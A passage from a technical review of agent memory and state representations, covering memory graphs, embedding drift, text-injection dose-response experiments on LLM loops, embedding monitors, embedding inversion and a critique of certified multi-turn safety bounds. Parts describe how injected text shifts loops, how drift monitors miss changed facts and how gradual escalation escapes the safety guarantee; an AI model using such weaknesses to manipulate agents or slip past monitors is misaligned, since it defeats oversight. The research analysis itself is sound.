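| Order of events and time between them | 49.6% | 88.1% |
| Facts that changed | 66.3% | 82.7% |
| Facts spread over several sessions | 64.1% | 67.3% |
| User's statement in one session | 93.9% | 96.1% |
| Assistant's statement in one session | 86.8% | 87.7% |

Accuracy on questions about time rose by 38.4 points before rounding. The database already contained the dates, but the program that wrote the prompt had left them out. In the mug task, step numbers would likewise show whether the white mug is currently "dirty" or "clean".

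The small changes in the last two rows are evidence that the dates caused the gain, since extra text alone might have helped in every row. Adding the dates made almost no difference on questions about company earnings calls, where the text already states the quarter. However, Rajah ran this experiment before finding a bug that removed other evidence from the prompt. Some of that evidence might have let the models work out the dates, so the gain could be smaller with the bug fixed.

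The bug is an example of a loss on reading. The program allowed 4,000 tokens for retrieved material and reserved half for passages of source text. It added passages until one didn't fit, then stopped. If the first passage was too long, the model received none. The usual retrieval scores didn't reveal this, because they measure what the search finds, not what reaches the prompt. Fixing the program while keeping the same graph raised accuracy on 78 questions about earnings calls from 38.5% to 71.8%. Rajah recommends logging how much of the retrieved text reaches the prompt, which seems like sensible advice for any agent with an external memory.

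Filtering search results by date can make them worse. When Niksarli and Baheti limited the results to facts valid at the time in question, the search found answers to three of eight temporal questions, compared with five for the ordinary search. They attribute this to the system fetching 100 candidates, many of them outdated versions, before applying the time limit. Eight questions is a very small sample, but a strict filter can also exclude the right fact when a user misremembers a date. SodaMem therefore ranks facts higher if their dates match, without excluding those whose dates are slightly off.

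Outdated edges can also lead a search to the wrong objects. If the graph still contains the outdated edge (white mug, on, shelf), a search that starts at the white mug could follow it to the shelf and return other objects there as if they were near the mug. Removing outdated edges only from the final list would leave those objects in the results, so Rajah's system applies its time limits at every step of the search.

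### Accuracy and cost under common conditions

Developers of memory systems usually report results with their own choice of model, prompts and judge. In *Memory in the LLM Era*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead rebuilt twelve systems in one framework with the same language models and embedding model. One of these systems, Zep, uses a graph with three layers: the original messages at the bottom, extracted triples in the middle, and groups of related entities at the top.

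The table shows nine of the twelve, with Qwen3.5-27B as the language model. LoCoMo has ten conversations of about 26,000 tokens each, with around 200 questions per conversation. A judge model marked each LoCoMo answer as correct or incorrect. The LongMemEval column gives F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, so the two columns aren't on the same scale.

| System | Structure | LoCoMo, correct | LongMemEval, F1 | Retrieval time |
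|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | Layered graph with original messages | 80.8% | Not finished | 536.8 ms |
| MemOS | Tree of summaries | 80.0% | 45.0 | 346.7 ms |
| MemTree | Tree of summaries | 75.6% | 49.6 | 24.5 ms |
| MemoryOS | Short-, mid- and long-term stores | 73.1% | 51.5 | 2,329.6 ms |
| LightMem | Layered store of summaries | 71.8% | 44.0 | 78.1 ms |
| Mem0 | Flat list of facts | 71.6% | 42.2 | 356.4 ms |
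| MemoryBank | Flat store of messages and summaries | 71.2% | 38.7 | 864.8 ms |
| Mem0g | Graph of triples | 71.0% | 43.4 | 3,783.1 ms |
| MemGAS | Graph with several levels of detail | 68.1% | 36.4 | 793.4 ms |

Graph-based systems appear at both ends of the LoCoMo ranking, so using a graph predicts little about a system's score. Wu and colleagues think that keeping the original messages matters more. Mem0g often does worse than Mem0, which they suggest may be because it relies on triples alone. The detailed scores support this. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, Mem0g's F1 on LongMemEval questions about the assistant's statements was 23, compared with 48 for Mem0. Mem0g did better on questions about time, scoring 35 to Mem0's 30.

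Chhikara and colleagues reported that the graph version scored about 2% higher than basic Mem0 on LoCoMo. Under shared test conditions, it scored about four percentage points lower than basic Mem0 with the 9-billion-parameter model and almost the same with the larger one. A stronger model seems to compensate for some of what the triples leave out, or to extract better triples.

Wu and colleagues also built a new memory system around a tree, then replaced the tree with a graph made by Zep's procedure and kept everything else the same. F1 on LoCoMo fell from 43.4 to 40.6. On questions about time, the graph did slightly better than the tree in this version (40.1 to 39.9) and clearly better in a version that processed the conversation one turn at a time (40.9 to 35.2).

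Zep has no LongMemEval score because it failed to build its graphs within two days on a server with eight A100 GPUs. For each new message, the system must extract entities, match them to existing nodes, remove duplicates and look for conflicts, and each step takes more work as the graph grows. Building the graphs for LoCoMo took several hours, and LongMemEval contains over a hundred times as much text. These results are for the open-source code released with Zep's paper. The commercial service has changed considerably since that release, and Zep's documentation gives its retrieval time as below 200 milliseconds.

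Mem0g takes nearly four seconds to retrieve memories, apparently because it calls a language model to find the entities in each query. This delay might be acceptable in a chat, but an agent that consults its memory before each of 200 actions would wait over 12 minutes in total.

Answering questions about old conversations is also rather different from acting, so Wu and colleagues ran eleven of the systems on MemoryArena, where agents shop, plan trips, search the web and solve problems in mathematics and physics. Zep had the highest average success rate, at 12.5%, and Mem0g the lowest, at 5.5%. No system completed any shopping or travel task. Zep's lead comes mainly from physics, where it solved 45% of the problems, but the physics scores are all multiples of 5%, which suggests there were only about 20 problems.

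Wu and colleagues conclude that existing memory systems are inadequate for long tasks. Their test can't quite establish this, because it includes no agent with access to the full history. Their default language model has 9 billion parameters and might have failed at these tasks with any memory system.

### Graphs against flat retrieval and the full history

Rusu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison with flat retrieval, using the same model to write answers in both systems. The graph system started from the five nodes most similar to the entities in the question and followed edges for up to two steps, collecting at most 15 nodes. The flat system retrieved the five most similar messages. Over all 500 LongMemEval questions, the judge accepted 45.4% of the graph system's answers and 53.6% of the flat system's. The graph system did better only on questions about time, by 29.3% to 27.8%,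 a difference of two questions out of 133.

This result is a reason for caution about simple graphs, but not about all graphs. Rusu and colleagues extracted the triples with GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and their graph didn't keep the original messages. Rajah's system keeps them and scored 94.0% on the same benchmark, compared with a published 71.2% for Zep and 60.2% for a model that received the full history. But Rajah used newer models and a different panel of judges, so the comparison gives little evidence of how much of the lead comes from the graph.

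The 60.2% figure also makes full histories look worse than they now are. A LongMemEval history has about 115,000 tokens, which many current models can read in one call. Wan and colleagues compiled published results for the benchmark together with estimates of cost. Four of them are useful here:

| System | Answering model | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SodaMem | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.8% | $1.61 |
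| Cersei, full history | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.6% | $33 |
| Cersei, embedding search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | $1.84 |
| Zep | GPT-4o-mini | 63.8% | $0.36 |

Both results from Cersei, another memory project, use the same answering model. Embedding search lowered accuracy by one point and cut the cost by a factor of 18. Most of the saving over using a full history therefore comes from retrieving less text, which doesn't require a graph.

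SodaMem's 92.8% is the best of three runs, whose median was 90.6%, and the same model wrote and judged the answers, so the score probably overstates its performance somewhat. The cost excludes judging the answers and building the memory, which holds 235,840 facts. If a user asks only one question about each history, building the memory may well cost more than everything else. Building it makes more sense for an assistant that uses the same memory for months.

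Mem0's scores in the same compilation range from 65.0%, in another group's test with GPT-4o-mini, to 94.4%, in the company's own 2026 report. Both numbers may be right, since the versions and models differ. A developer choosing a memory system would do better to test two or three on their own tasks than to rely on these rankings.

### Learning what to use and what to delete

In most memory graphs, an edge is either present or absent. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Experience to Strategy*, give each edge a weight and learn the weights from rewards. Their graph has a layer of past questions, a layer of simplified action sequences and a layer of strategies written in words. For a new question q, the score of a strategy m adds up every path that leads to it:

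ρ(m | q) = Σ sim(q, qᵢ) × w(qᵢ, tⱼ) × w(tⱼ, m)

Here qᵢ is a past question, tⱼ is an action sequence and w is the weight of an edge. During training, the agent answers the question once with the strategy in its prompt and once without it. The method strengthens the paths that lead to a strategy that raises the reward and weakens the paths that lead to one that lowers it. Unlike similarity, this comparison measures whether a memory helps.

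On seven question-answering benchmarks, the average score rose from 0.334 to 0.365 with Qwen3-8B and from 0.279 to 0.351 with Qwen3-4B. A simpler baseline, Direct Trajectory, already reached 0.352 and 0.325, so the learned graph contributed less than half of each gain. The graph stores lessons from earlier tasks, so it could record that an agent should check the shelves before washing anything, but not where the white mug is now.

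A memory graph that is never pruned becomes harder to search as it grows. When Wu and colleagues increased the length of the LongMemEval histories from half to twice their normal size, nearly every system's score declined steadily. Scores fell most on questions about facts that had changed, because a longer history contains more outdated versions of each fact.

Rusu and colleagues tried to limit this growth by scoring each node:

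score = 0.35 × recency + 0.25 × frequency + 0.20 × centrality + 0.20 × turn decay

Recency falls with the time since the system last used the node, frequency rises with the number of times the system has used it, and centrality rises with its number of edges. Turn decay falls with the number of conversational turns since the node was created. The system deletes any node with a score below 0.10. On a graph of 27,021 nodes, this removed 9.8%. The share of correct answers fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 0.6.

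The saving is modest, and the loss is probably small. The experiment applied the rule only once, so it gives no evidence about repeated deletion over months. The rule also favours records the agent has used before. It would eventually delete a record such as "cabinet 1 is empty", which has few edges and no recent use, although the agent may need that record if the white mug breaks.

Deletion is also incomplete if other records depend on the deleted one. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a claim in a user's profile can stay active after the system removes the conversation that supported it. If a user asks an assistant to forget a medical appointment, the system must also find and remove anything it inferred from that appointment, such as a diagnosis. Nguyen and colleagues consider it an open question how reliably current systems can do this.

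### What a graph offers a controller

A graph gives a controller named variables. The goal of the mug task can be a short list of edges, such as (white mug, on, desk) and (white mug, has condition, clean). A program can compare this list with the current graph and report the missing edges, which provide a crude error signal for a feedback controller. After step 5, only the edge to the desk is missing.

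A developer can also correct one edge without changing the rest of the graph, whereas a model that rewrites a summary may alter other facts. If the edges carry source links and transaction times, an investigator can see what the database contained when the agent made a bad decision and where each fact came from. To know what the model acted on, the investigator also needs a log of the excerpts placed in the prompt. Similarly, an edit affects the next action only if retrieval puts the changed edge into the prompt.

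The standard mathematical tools of control are harder to apply to a memory graph because it gains nodes and edges as the agent runs. These tools usually describe the state as a fixed-length vector, so that a controller can, for example, multiply it by a fixed matrix to compute the control input. A designer could restrict the graph to a fixed set of entities and relations, but this removes much of the reason for using a graph and leaves something close to a form with fields.

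Graphs also have no obvious measure of the distance between them. One option is to count the edits needed to turn one graph into another. Changing the white mug from "clean" to "dirty" then counts as much as changing the colour of a cabinet, although only the first affects the task. A controller that tries to reduce this distance could make many irrelevant corrections before the important one.

The dynamics are also discontinuous. In Rusu and colleagues' system, an entity with a similarity of 0.921 to an existing node merges with it, while one with a similarity of 0.919 gets its own node. A slight change in the wording of an observation can therefore change which edges the graph contains. Retrieval adds another jump when it keeps only the top five results. Methods that use derivatives to predict the effect of a small input don't work across such jumps. Xia and colleagues' edge weights vary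 continuously, but only while the set of edges stays the same.

A language model extracts the graph, so the same conversation may not produce the same graph twice. Rajah found that rebuilding the graph alone changed LongMemEval scores by more than most of the improvements worth testing. In control terms, this is a disturbance inside the state-update function. A developer who changes the retrieval method and rebuilds the graph at the same time can't tell which caused the result.

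## Embedding vectors of the whole context

An embedding has the fixed length and the measure of distance that a memory graph lacks. An encoder ψ turns the text x(t) in the agent's context at step t into a point

e(t) = ψ(x(t))

with the same number of coordinates at every step, often 384 or 1,536. A run of the agent becomes a path through this space, and researchers have started to describe such paths in the vocabulary of dynamics, with terms such as drift and attractor.

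### Distance, drift and spread

The usual measure of how close two vectors are is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Writing sim for this number or a corrected version of it, local drift compares each point with the one before, and global drift compares it with the start:

local drift(t) = 1 − sim(e(t), e(t−1))

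global drift(t) = 1 − sim(e(t), e(0))

An agent that keeps switching between two topics has high local drift but returns close to its starting point every other step, while one that changes the subject slowly has low local drift but ends up far from where it started.

Raw cosine similarities are hard to interpret because many encoders place all texts within a narrow cone, so even unrelated sentences get high scores. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) corrects for this with a curve fitted to sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. The curve never slopes downwards, so the correction never reverses the order of two pairs. The corrected scores have a rank correlation of about 0.86 with human judgments.

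Tacheny measures the spread of a group of vectors by averaging them, rescaling the average to length 1, and taking the largest value of 1 − sim between this centre and any member. A cluster is a stretch of consecutive steps in which each point stays close to the last one and the spread stays below a limit, with a few exceptions allowed. Tacheny calls the centre of a cluster an attractor, using the word more loosely than mathematicians do. In mathematics, an attractor draws in nearby starting points, and a single path isn't enough to show that.

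Drift also depends on which text the encoder reads. Tacheny encodes only the latest text, but if the encoder reads the whole context, its inputs at successive steps are nearly the same. Suppose, as a simplification, that it averages the vectors v(1), …, v(t) of the separate steps. Then

e(t) − e(t−1) = (v(t) − e(t−1)) / t

At step 100, a new observation moves the context embedding only 1% of the way towards the observation's own embedding. The path appears to settle even if the agent is doing something different at every step, so falling drift in a whole-context embedding is poor evidence that a run is converging.

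### A loop that settles and a loop that wanders

Tacheny ran two loops for 50 steps each with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Both began with the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations", and each new sentence replaced the old one. In one loop, Tacheny prompted the model to make the sentence slightly more fluent while preserving its meaning exactly. In the other, the prompt was to summarise the sentence and then negate the main idea.

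| | Paraphrase loop | Negation loop |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous sentence | 0.82 to 0.95 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the first sentence | About 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Clusters found | One to five, depending on the limit on spread | None |

The prompt clearly made a large difference. Tacheny describes the paraphrase loop as contractive, but a contraction brings different starting points closer together. This loop had only one starting point, so the result is better evidence that its path stays within a region. The paper also reports that spread falls steadily from cluster to cluster, but at the strictest limit the five clusters have spreads of 0.065, 0.040, 0.040, 0.097 and 0.080.

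Staying within a region didn't preserve the meaning either. The final sentence describes a "profound, shared emotional experience" and no longer mentions generations. An agent that rewrote its own notes this way could add and lose facts while its drift looked harmless.

Tacheny argues that the results would hold under any rescaling of similarity that preserves order. This argument does not cover a change of encoder, because a different encoder can reverse which of two pairs is closer. Tacheny used only one encoder and left the comparison with others to future work.

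### How much text it takes to move a loop

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) tested whether injecting text into running loops changed where they ended. The main experiments ran GPT-4o-mini for 30 steps with three state-update functions: "append" adds each output to the context, "replace" keeps only the latest output, and "dialog" appends outputs with speaker labels. By default, the loops kept only the last 12,000 characters of context.

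For the main measure, an encoder turned the last 4,000 characters of the context, about six or seven steps, into a vector. A clustering program then grouped the vectors. A run counted as switched if it ended in a different cluster from a paired run without the injection.

In the append loop, injecting about 40 tokens from late in another run of the same kind was enough for half of the runs to switch clusters, and the share levelled off near 67%. But two runs with no injection ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, because the model samples its words at random. The injection therefore accounts for at most about 32 percentage points of that 67%.

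Many of the runs that left their cluster at the injection did not stay out of it. Kaplanski counted the runs that were still outside their original cluster at the end and, separately, the smaller number that ended in the cluster they had first jumped to. The full-history loops included 200 runs at each dose up to 400 tokens and 100 at each larger dose.

| Append loop | Context limited to 12,000 characters | Full history |
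|---|---|---|
| Left the original cluster and stayed out | 36% at 400 tokens | About 50% at 400 tokens, 75–80% at 1,500 |
| Ended in the cluster it first jumped to | About 16% at doses up to 400 tokens | 51% at 1,500 tokens, 32% at 2,000 |

The fall from 51% to 32% is probably largely an artefact. Just after a large injection, the encoder reads mostly injected text, so the "cluster it first jumped to" reflects that text more than the model's behaviour. When Kaplanski ran the loops for another 50 steps, the dip shrank from about 14 points to 4, with a confidence interval that included zero.

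The two columns differ because of what the loop keeps in context. Under the 12,000-character limit, the injected text drops out within 10 to 15 steps, and much of its effect is then lost.

In Kaplanski's first tests of replace loops, nearly every run switched after text was injected, but this is weak evidence about the model because the injected text became the whole of the next state. When Kaplanski instead let the model read the injected text once and kept the model's own output as the state, only 12% to 32% of runs switched.

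The choice of text to encode changed the results too. At 400 tokens, when the encoder read the last 4,000 characters, about 16% of limited-context runs ended in the cluster they had jumped to, compared with 27% when the encoder read only the final reply. The experiments also covered only OpenAI models, with a partial repeat on GPT-4.1-nano.

### Attractors in conversations between models

In Ko and Geiping (2026), *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, first against copies of themselves and then against other models in 17 pairings. An encoder turned each reply into 384 numbers, from which Ko and Geiping subtracted the average for the topic. They then measured how much closer two models ended up when they debated each other:

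C = 1 − ‖m_A − m_B‖ / ‖s_A − s_B‖

Here m_A and m_B are the final points of models A and B after debating each other, and s_A and s_B are their final points after each debated its own copy. C averaged 23.6%. It was 68% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano, and slightly negative for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash, which ended a little farther apart.

The models did not move equally. The pull on model A is the fraction of the way that it moved from its own endpoint towards its partner's:

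α = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average, 0.67, and Claude Haiku the lowest, 0.27. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku already did, so the movement corresponds to a visible change in the text. Random variation probably inflates α somewhat. If a debate between copies happens to end in an unusual place, the model's next debate will tend to end nearer its average, and the formula counts part of that return as pull.

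The claim that each model has its own separate region is weaker than it looks. Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the first model's own spread, W_A. They treat a result above 1 as a sign of separation, and every model passes. But for any two groups of points,

average squared distance = W_A + W_B + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

where μ_A and μ_B are the centres of the groups. Dividing by W_A always gives at least 1, even if the groups have the same centre. Better evidence comes from a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. In a two-dimensional projection, grouping by model scored 0.066 and grouping by topic −0.032. Random relabelling almost never did as well as grouping by model, so models do leave a detectable mark, but their regions overlap heavily.

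A second encoder, with 768 numbers per reply, ranked the pairings similarly. The value for the two GPT models rose from 68% to 70%, while the value for Grok and Gemini Flash fell from −1% to −13%. Other choices affected the results more. Averaging endpoints across topics before comparing them raised the mean contraction to 44% and reversed which model pulled harder in 7 of the 17 pairings. Projecting the second encoder's vectors onto two dimensions raised the value for Qwen 3.5 with Grok from 21% to 69%. Plots of these paths are nearly always two-dimensional, so the distances they show may be misleading.

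### Why the vector is usually a measurement

In control theory notation, e(t) is an output y(t), and the encoder is the function h that produces it. The agent computes its next text from its present text and normally does not receive e(t). Two texts with the same vector can lead to different continuations, so in general no rule computes e(t+1) from e(t) and the next input alone. Tacheny and Kaplanski treat the text as the state and the embedding as a way of observing it. The acting model does, however, compute with its own internal vectors.

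The mug task shows what a vector can miss. A very crude encoder counts how often each word occurs in the user's request and in every action and observation up to step 5, when the agent holds a clean white mug. The table compares this history with four altered versions.

| Change to the history | Cosine similarity | Right next action |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out step 5, so the mug is still dirty | 0.987 | Wash the mug |
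| After washing, "The white mug is dirty" | 0.996 | Wash it again |
| Swap "dirty" in step 3 with "clean" in step 5 | 1.000 | Wash the mug |
| Reword step 1 as "Look inside cabinet 1. Nothing is there" | 0.986 | Take the mug to the desk |

The harmless rewording in the last row moves the vector about four times as far as the change from "clean" to "dirty" in the second row. An alarm set not to go off for the rewording would also not go off for a failed wash. The third row has a similarity of exactly 1 because word counts don't record word order.

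Neural encoders account for order and meaning, so their numbers would differ, but they have related weaknesses. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tested retrieval systems on pairs of documents that differed only in a negation, with one query for each document. A system passed if it ranked the pair correctly for both queries, which random ranking does a quarter of the time. Most systems scored about the same as random ranking or worse, and those that compare single vectors were among the weakest. In Ko and Geiping's debates, Grok's replies when supporting a claim and when opposing it ended close together in the embedding space, although their stances stayed far apart.

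A general-purpose encoder learns to put texts on related subjects close together, so "the mug is clean" and "the mug is dirty" get similar vectors even though they describe different states. Training an encoder to predict rewards and next states, as Subramanian and colleagues do, could produce a vector that is close to a sufficient state, but the encoder would have to be trained for the agent's own kind of task.

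### How much text one vector can hold

A vector can also contain far more of the text than its use for measuring similarity suggests. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to reconstruct a text from its embedding. The method repeatedly embeds its current guess, compares the result with the target vector and revises the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

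Recovering text from embeddings at first required access to the encoder, so that the attacker could test each guess. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed how to translate vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one without any matching pairs of vectors, and then extracted information about the original documents. A company that stores only the embeddings of its agents' conversations should therefore protect those embeddings much as it would protect the conversations.

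A long agent history can't be recovered exactly from a vector of 768 numbers, which holds 24,576 bits at 32 bits per number. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token needs up to 17 bits, so 32 tokens need at most 544 bits and fit easily, but a history of 50,000 tokens could need 850,000 bits. Even if predictable wording reduced this to 4 bits per token, the total would be about eight times the vector's capacity, so many different histories must share a vector. Encoders also limit input length. The one in Kaplanski's experiments accepts 8,191 tokens, so a program would have to cut or split a longer history first.

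A vector can contain information that a similarity search can't use. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) studies which sets of documents such a search can return. In two dimensions, vectors of length 1 lie on a circle, so the two documents closest to any query are always neighbours. With 46 documents, only 46 of the 1,035 possible pairs can be the top two results, however the user words the query.

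More dimensions allow queries to retrieve more sets of documents, but the number is still limited. The ranking of n documents depends only on which side of each of n(n−1)/2 planes the query falls. In d dimensions, these planes divide the space into a number of regions that grows no faster than n to the power 2(d−1). The number of sets of k documents grows like n to the power k. So if k is larger than 2(d−1) and there are enough documents, there are sets that no query can retrieve.

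When k is small, precision is a tighter limit than dimension. Four dimensions are in principle enough to return any pair from any number of documents. One way is to give each document its own angle θ and the vector (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ)/√2. For the pair at angles a and b, there is then a query that ranks documents by

−(1 − cos(θ − a))(1 − cos(θ − b))

which is zero for the wanted pair and negative for all others. But suppose there are 46 evenly spaced documents, and one unwanted document sits between the wanted two. With this query, its cosine similarity is only about 0.00003 below theirs. A trained encoder is unlikely to place texts that precisely.

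Weller, Boratko and colleagues built a test of this problem, with 50,000 short texts about what people like and queries that each match two of them. The queries cover nearly every pair among 46 of the texts. The single-vector models they tried in 2025 found fewer than 20% of the right texts among their top 100 results, while keyword search did far better. The test is deliberately harsh, since most real collections don't need every combination, but agents sometimes need unusual ones. To decide whether it may use the blue mug, the household agent needs the user's condition and the record of every place it has searched, and those texts have little in common. Several separate searches would probably work better than one.

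### Monitoring and lookup

A vector of 1,536 numbers takes up about 6 kilobytes however long the history is, and comparing two of them takes a few thousand arithmetic operations. A developer can therefore record one at every step and raise an alarm when drift passes a threshold. The alarm needs a baseline from undisturbed runs. In loops like Kaplanski's, a rule that flagged any run ending in a different cluster from a reference run would flag about a third of undisturbed runs. Such a monitor is best at detecting that an agent has changed the subject, and is poor at checking whether a particular fact in the context is right.

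Vectors can also serve as keys to past experience. In Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), *Agentic Episodic Control*, a language model first describes the current situation in words, and a fixed encoder turns the description into a vector z. The memory holds entries of the form

(z, best action so far, highest return seen)

When the language model classifies the next choice as important, the agent finds the entry with the highest cosine similarity to z and repeats that entry's action. Otherwise, a model chooses the action using a graph of the places visited.

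Yang and colleagues report that on five tasks in a text version of the BabyAI grid world, the agent needed between a sixth and a half as much experience as the comparison methods. Lookup was only one part of the system, so this doesn't show how much the vectors contributed. Here the embedding affects the agent's behaviour, so its weaknesses can cause wrong actions. If the nearest entry to "holding a dirty white mug" comes from an episode with a clean one, the agent will carry the dirty mug to the desk. Storing the highest return is also risky in a highly random environment, because one lucky result can keep a bad action in memory indefinitely.

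### Safety certificates in embedding space

A fixed, bounded space makes it possible to attempt proofs about whole conversations. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, seek a lower bound on the probability that a chatbot stays safe for k turns while a user tries to manipulate it. An encoder maps the dialogue so far to a point, and the space has a safe region and an unsafe one. Suppose that from every safe point, whatever the attacker does within set limits, the next point is safe with probability at least p. The probability of staying safe for k turns is then at least

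p^k

With p = 0.95, the bound is 0.60 after 10 turns and 0.36 after 20. To get higher bounds, Liu and colleagues divide the safe region into a few "modes" and bound the risk of staying in a mode separately from the risk of moving between modes. They add a second bound, β^k, where β is the lowest probability that a turn keeps the dialogue safe and preserves a given share of its distance from the unsafe region.

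The certified lower bounds for five turns range from 0.28 for Vicuna-7B to 0.55 for GPT-4o. In tests with a gradually escalating attack, 46% of Vicuna-7B's conversations and 78% of GPT-4o's stayed safe, both above these bounds.

The paper's mathematics has two problems. The paper presents β^k as an improvement when β is greater than p, but every dialogue that stays safe and keeps its distance also stays safe, so β can't be greater than p if both are exact minima. By the paper's formula, the bound that combines modes with β equals the mode bound multiplied by a further power of β. Since β is at most 1, the combined bound should never be the higher of the two, yet the reported five-turn values for LLaMA-2 are 0.36 for the combined bound and 0.34 for modes alone. The certified values are therefore hard to rely on as they stand.

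Even a correct proof of this kind about the vectors would not guarantee the same result for the text. Boundedness is a very weak assumption, since any encoder that rescales its vectors to length 1 satisfies it. The stronger assumption is that the embedding is a state, meaning that the next vector depends only on the current vector, the user's message and the reply. Suppose two dialogues have the same vector, but in one of them the user has already persuaded the model to ignore a rule. A single value of p can cover both only if it is low enough for the worse one, and the method does not find the worst text that maps to each vector.

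The proof also treats safety as a property of the vector, whereas the experiments measured it with a detector that looked for refusals and forbidden keywords in the text. A harmful instruction and a warning against it may have very similar vectors, so showing that every text in the safe region is safe would require a separate argument.

The formal guarantee also covers only a narrow set of attacks, those that change up to five characters of a reference message. It doesn't cover an attacker who rephrases a request or builds up to it over several turns. Liu and colleagues offer only test results for those attacks.

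Finally, they estimated the probabilities for each mode from 100 samples. Even if all 100 were safe, a failure rate of 3% per turn would still be consistent with the data at 95% confidence, and that rate would lower the bound for five turns to 0.86.

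## Cached activations, memory tokens and recurrent states

A model can carry some of its internal numbers into the next step and compute with them directly, whereas an encoder's vector is usually only a measurement of the agent's text. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls this latent memory, as opposed to memory in readable text. These numbers may be a cache of past activations, a few trained vectors that stand for a longer text, or the fixed-size state of a recurrent network.

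| State | What goes in | Update | What comes out | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache | A new token | Append its keys and values at every layer | A weighted average of the stored values | Grows with every token |
| Memory tokens | A stretch of text and, in some designs, the old vectors | A trained network computes new vectors | Vectors that the model reads as if they were tokens | Usually fixed |
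| Recurrent state | A new token | Combine it with the old state | A vector for the next layer | Fixed |

### The KV cache

At each layer, a transformer computes a key and a value for every token, and a query q for the token it is working on. It compares the query with the key of each token p so far, which gives a score a_p(q), and then averages the values v_p with weights that depend on the scores:

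o(q) = Σ e^(a_p(q)) v_p / Σ e^(a_p(q))

In the usual design, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its keys and values stay the same when new tokens arrive, and the KV cache stores them for reuse. Suppose an agent with a 50,000-token history writes a 40-token reply. Without a cache, the model would reprocess the whole history for every new token, about 2 million token computations in all. With a cache, it needs about 50,000, and far fewer if the server still has the cache from the previous step.

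This saving takes a lot of memory. Each layer has several sets of keys and values, called key-value heads, so the cache needs

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

for each token, where the 2 counts the key and the value. With 32 layers, 8 heads, dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number, that is 131,072 bytes. A history of 100,000 tokens then takes up about 13.1 GB, while its text needs only about 0.2 MB at 17 bits per token. These are ordinary dimensions. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) gives 36 layers, 8 heads and dimension 128 for Qwen3-8B, which comes to 147,456 bytes per token.

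The cache is large but, like the model's other activations, contains no information about the past that the tokens lack. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this on six small models in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. When always choosing the most likely token, each model generated the same 30 tokens with the cache as without it.

Qasim and colleagues also propose replacing most of the cache with the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. For Gemma 3-4B, they put one such vector at 5 KB and a token's keys and values at 136 KB. But their equations reconstruct each layer's keys and values from the residual vector at that layer. Storing the vectors for all 34 layers would take 170 KB per token, more than the cache. A single vector from the bottom of the network would be enough in principle, but the model would have to rerun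 the layers above it, which the cache avoids.

### What eviction and quantization discard

A server can shrink the cache by evicting entries, meaning that it deletes the keys and values of some tokens. *ResKV* (2026) identifies exactly what this removes. If E is the set of evicted tokens, attention loses two sums:

Σ e^(a_p(q)) v_p and Σ e^(a_p(q)), over the tokens p in E

Let w be the share of attention that the evicted tokens would have received, o_E the average of their values, and o_M the average of the remaining tokens' values. The full output is (1 − w)o_M + w·o_E, and after eviction it is o_M, so the error is w(o_E − o_M). In the mug task, the entries for "Cabinet 1 is empty" might get 1% of the attention while the agent washes the white mug, but 60% if that mug breaks and the agent needs another. Both w and o_E depend on the future query q, so the server can't compute them in advance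 and keep only the results. It has to predict which tokens will matter, as a summarizer does.

In tests by Qasim and colleagues, five eviction methods reproduced only 5–28% of the tokens that the full cache produced. This measure is harsh because one early change of wording can alter everything after it without making the answer wrong. Task results can look much better. *StepKV* (2026), which compresses the cache taking the agent's steps into account, reports higher answer scores than the full cache on BrowseComp-Plus, a web-research benchmark, with histories of over 100,000 tokens. The method also made the model run faster.

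Quantization keeps every token but stores each number with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 would reduce the 13.1 GB cache to about 3.3 GB, plus a little for scaling factors. Rounding discards small differences between numbers, so every entry becomes slightly inaccurate, whereas eviction removes some entries and leaves the rest exact.

### Agents that edit their own cache

Deleting an old line from the prompt can cost more than keeping it, because the keys and values of later tokens depend on that line and the server must recompute them all. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, on 100 BrowseComp-Plus tasks, trimming the text to the latest 12 rounds of tool responses cost 1.85 times as much as keeping the full context.

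Their alternative leaves the text alone and gives the agent's program three operations on the cache. "Append" adds a token's entries, "drop" hides chosen entries from all later attention, and "repos" renumbers the positions of the remaining ones. Renumbering matters because models encode each token's position in its key, and without it a long run can reach the model's position limit even if the cache is small. In the common scheme that encodes position p as a rotation R(p), moving a key K to position q takes one multiplication:

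K ← R(q) R(p)⁻¹ K

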